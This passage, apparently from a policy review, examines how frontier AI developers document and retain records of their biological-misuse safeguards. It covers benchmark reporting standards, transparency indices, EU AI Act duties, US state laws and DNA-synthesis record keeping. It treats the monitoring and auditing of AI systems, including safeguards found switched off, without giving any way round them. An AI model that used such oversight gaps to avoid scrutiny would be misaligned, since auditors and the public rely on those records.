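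The benchmarks were limited for a different reason, because models had come close to the top score on most of them. Although a low score is reassuring, a high score is hard to interpret because written questions leave out much of the laboratory skill and equipment that a weapon requires. Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its protections for Opus 4, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger either.

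All of these models are now old. The review also covers what models can do, and even the clearest of these benchmark results do not measure how often a safeguard fails.

### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

Two months later, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of what a developer should report about each benchmark. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and compare their standard to the reporting guidelines that medical journals use for clinical trials. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

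| Group | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The capability tested, the results that would confirm or rule out concern, and an example question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading rules, and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out the model's ability |
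| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers recruited the people, or another comparison with a reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, a forecast for near-future models, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

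The elicitation group matters most for safeguards. A reader who knows which protections were on can tell whether refusals might explain a low score.

McCaslin and colleagues also respond to the usual objection that details are too dangerous to publish. They say the developer can leave those details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. This would have worked for Anthropic's unpublished rubric.

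STREAM assesses only how well developers report a test, so a developer could meet every criterion by clearly describing a poor benchmark. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and trials with human participants. Most safeguard tests are red-teaming, and no comparable checklist yet exists for such tests in biology.

### Three system cards scored against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored each criterion separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment. McCaslin and Righetti had helped write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of it.

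For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the criterion on some test. No report met the other seven. The counts for single tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one laboratory-protocol test but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's highest count for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. No company published an example question, fully described how it had elicited the model's ability, or said what result would have changed its conclusion.

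All three reports predate STREAM, so their scores are a baseline for later comparisons, not evidence that anyone ignored the standard. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, so other developers' reports would probably have scored lower.

The omissions could change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have hidden a real improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI did not break an existing rule.

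Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the others. The comparison is rough because one of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, but it still gives readers a much better idea of the model's ability than a chart of Gemini models alone.

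### Safeguards in the transparency indices

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that the developers of 30 widely used agents documented their products fairly well but disclosed much less about safety. The index has 45 fields of information for each agent, drawn from public documents and correspondence with the developers. Of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty, compared with 92 of the other 1,110.

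Staufer and colleagues found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and no internal safety results for 25. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards for the agent itself. For the others, readers have at best test results for the underlying model without the agent's tools.

The index also describes some of the records that users can see. Ten agents show a detailed trace of their actions, and six show only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only notify users when they reach a limit. The developers may keep fuller logs internally. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent to sign its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website confirm that a request came from OpenAI's agent. An auditor could compare the website's records with OpenAI's log to look for missing entries.

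An agent may have safeguards that the index by Staufer and colleagues doesn't record. They wrote "none" when they could confirm that something didn't exist and "none found" when they couldn't find it. They did not count features of the underlying model or test the agents, and only four of the 30 developers gave substantive comments. They also left out agents built for a single field, so the index doesn't cover specialised biology agents.

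The other survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Several match records that an auditor of biology safeguards would want: how the company processed its training data, whether it measured the effect of its safeguards, whether outsiders could reproduce those measurements, how it enforces its usage policy, and how it tracks model versions.

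The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote many indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Among the large developers that took part in both years, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, though some of the questions had changed.

Anthropic disclosed enough to meet all but two of the indicators that OpenAI met. One of the two covered the policy on how long the company keeps users' data, which an auditor needs to know before requesting a log. Anthropic has since published detailed retention rules for its most capable models.

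Wan and colleagues' transparency index gave developers credit for disclosing a safeguard's effect, whether the effect was large or small, so its scores don't measure safety. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but that doesn't show that its models are harder to misuse than Anthropic's.

Surveys like these also assume that the documents are accurate. Anthropic's February risk report described its biology classifiers while they were switched off for about 50,000 contractors, and a surveyor could have given that description full marks. A surveyor also cannot tell whether a company that published nothing ran no tests, kept the results private or gave them to a government institute. Answering those questions requires the underlying records, and companies may discard any that the law does not require them to keep.

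### Europe's documentation duties

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation. Under Annex XI, the documentation must describe how the provider trained the model, where the data came from and how the provider curated it, for example by filtering. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also document its evaluation results, its adversarial testing, and adaptations such as alignment training and fine-tuning. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so the leading models from every large developer qualify.

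The provider gives this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities when they ask for it. Companies that build products on the model get a narrower set of information, and the public has no right to either.

Providers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, the code's transparency chapter covers the documentation required of all providers, and its safety and security chapter covers the additional requirements for systemic risk. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers with the most advanced models.

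Signatories must keep earlier versions of their documentation for at least ten years after the model's release, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. A similar period applies to American developers that haven't signed, because Article 54 of the Act requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years.

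The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including powers to request information and access to models, began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts on 2 August 2027, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

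### What signatories owe the AI Office

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls for several records that an auditor could use. A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it assesses risks, which risks it accepts and which safeguards it will add at each level of risk. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. A change like Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons would therefore leave a dated explanation, provided the threshold is part of the framework.

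At least once a year, the signatory must also assess whether it followed its own framework and record any instances in which it did not. This record is probably the most useful document for an outside auditor because it is the company's internal list of failures, though it includes only those the company has noticed.

Before releasing a model, the signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. Every signatory must assess chemical and biological risks, among others. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators unless the developer either can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed or has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The second exception could matter because so few organisations can test biology safeguards. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as is necessary to assess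 or reduce systemic risk.

The Code notes that information about a serious incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns of the incident. Signatories therefore commit to tracking relevant information in advance, and to keeping what they gather about a serious incident for at least five years.

Nearly all of these records are descriptions, which is a weakness because a developer can accurately describe its biology filter but delete the list of documents the filter removed, or report a guard's error rates but discard the answers used to calculate them. The safety chapter also applies to models, not complete AI systems, although signatories have to consider the surrounding software when they assess risk. It sets no minimum period for keeping an agent's tool calls or a guard's ordinary decisions.

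### Europe's logging duty for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rule about logs applies to a different category, high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed this duty. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, for example in hiring or policing, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

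Few biology agents would fall under it even then. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include biological research, and systems developed solely for scientific research are exempt from the Act. The Act could well require six months of logs for a hospital's diagnostic agent but not for an agent that designs proteins. Legislators wrote the list mainly to protect the people a system makes decisions about, and the victims of a biological attack would be a different group.

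### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and, with every new frontier model, a report with a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Each must also send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that misrepresents a biology safeguard could break the law.

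The law lets developers redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could then read what a company left out of its published report. This retention duty covers the text of the report but not the raw test answers or logs behind it.

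Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, as Goyal and colleagues explain, and it did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's eleven months without biology classifiers on its contractor platforms would probably not have qualified either, since Anthropic found no resulting harm. A missing safeguard is the kind of failure auditors most want to know about, but developers usually don't have to report one under this definition.

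California also passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. Rules for auditors can make their conclusions more trustworthy but don't by themselves create the logs an auditor would examine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but has a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours. Companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before release. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* proposes a single reporting standard for that period that would serve SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. One standard would save developers work and make their reports easier to compare.

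Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. If developers delete unflagged requests after 30 days, an auditor who checks a biology guard once a year would find only about a twelfth of that year's unflagged requests. Developers would need to keep a sample for longer or let the auditor test a sample every month.

### Federal promises and proposals

No federal law adds to these duties. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is a bill and has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

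The White House has a separate framework for testing models before release. A June 2026 executive order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days in advance. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was confidential, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI said it had submitted Astra. An outsider can't tell from this whether anyone tested Astra's biology safeguards or what standard the government applied.

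In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) argues that governments should require a risk report every six months and regular reviews by an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted reports, have access to the most capable models and publish an assessment, with few restrictions beyond protecting confidential information. Those terms are better than SecureBio's in October, when it still needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

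Anthropic also wants to stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. This would address much of the concern about reviewers who depend on a company's goodwill. But the proposed duties for developers include no minimum period for keeping guard decisions or agent logs, so a company might delete the evidence before the evaluator arrives.

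### The records that DNA-synthesis companies keep

Companies that make synthetic DNA have followed a stricter practice for years. US government guidance, first issued in 2010 and revised in 2023, asks them to keep the customer's details, the sequence ordered and the delivery information for at least eight years. It also asks them to keep records of any follow-up screening, even for orders they turn down. The guidance isn't binding in itself, and the new US rules on DNA orders may set different retention periods.

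The eight-year retention period for synthesis records is nearly a hundred times as long as the 30 days for which AI developers typically keep unflagged text. Synthesis companies also keep records of the orders they filled, not just those they refused, so investigators can go back to an order that seemed harmless at the time. An AI developer that deletes unflagged text before flagged text loses the records needed for that kind of review.

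Some of the difference is justified. A DNA order is a short record from an identified customer, and it leads to a physical product. An AI company's logs contain huge numbers of private conversations, nearly all unrelated to biology. Keeping everything for eight years would seriously invade users' privacy and give thieves a large target.

A narrower rule could avoid most of that by requiring developers to keep long-term records only of agent runs that use biological design tools or prepare an order for DNA. These runs are the closest equivalent to a synthesis order, and many of the customers are organisations that already keep laboratory records. The signed design histories that RAND has proposed could then link an agent's log to the synthesis company's file.

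For now, the law mostly requires summaries and descriptions. The table counts commitments under the EU Code as required, although they bind only the companies that signed it.

| Stage | Records the law now secures | Records left to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | EU: description of data sources and filtering methods | Corpus fingerprints, removal counts, samples of removed and kept documents |
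| Alignment training | EU: description of alignment training and fine-tuning, for models with systemic risk | Preference data, intermediate checkpoints, fingerprints of the served weights |
| Tests before release | EU: evaluation methods and results. California: published summaries, with any redacted text kept for five years | Raw answers, grading decisions, failed attacks, hours spent |
| Deployment | EU: six months of logs for high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Guard decisions, agents' tool calls, human approvals, lists of exempt accounts |
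| Incidents | EU Code: records of serious incidents for five years. California: reports to the state, normally within 15 days. New York: reports within 72 hours, from 2027 | Near misses, and failures outside the legal definitions |
| Outside review | EU Code: independent evaluation, with exceptions. Illinois: annual audits from 2028 | Early drafts, requests for access that the developer refused, redacted findings |
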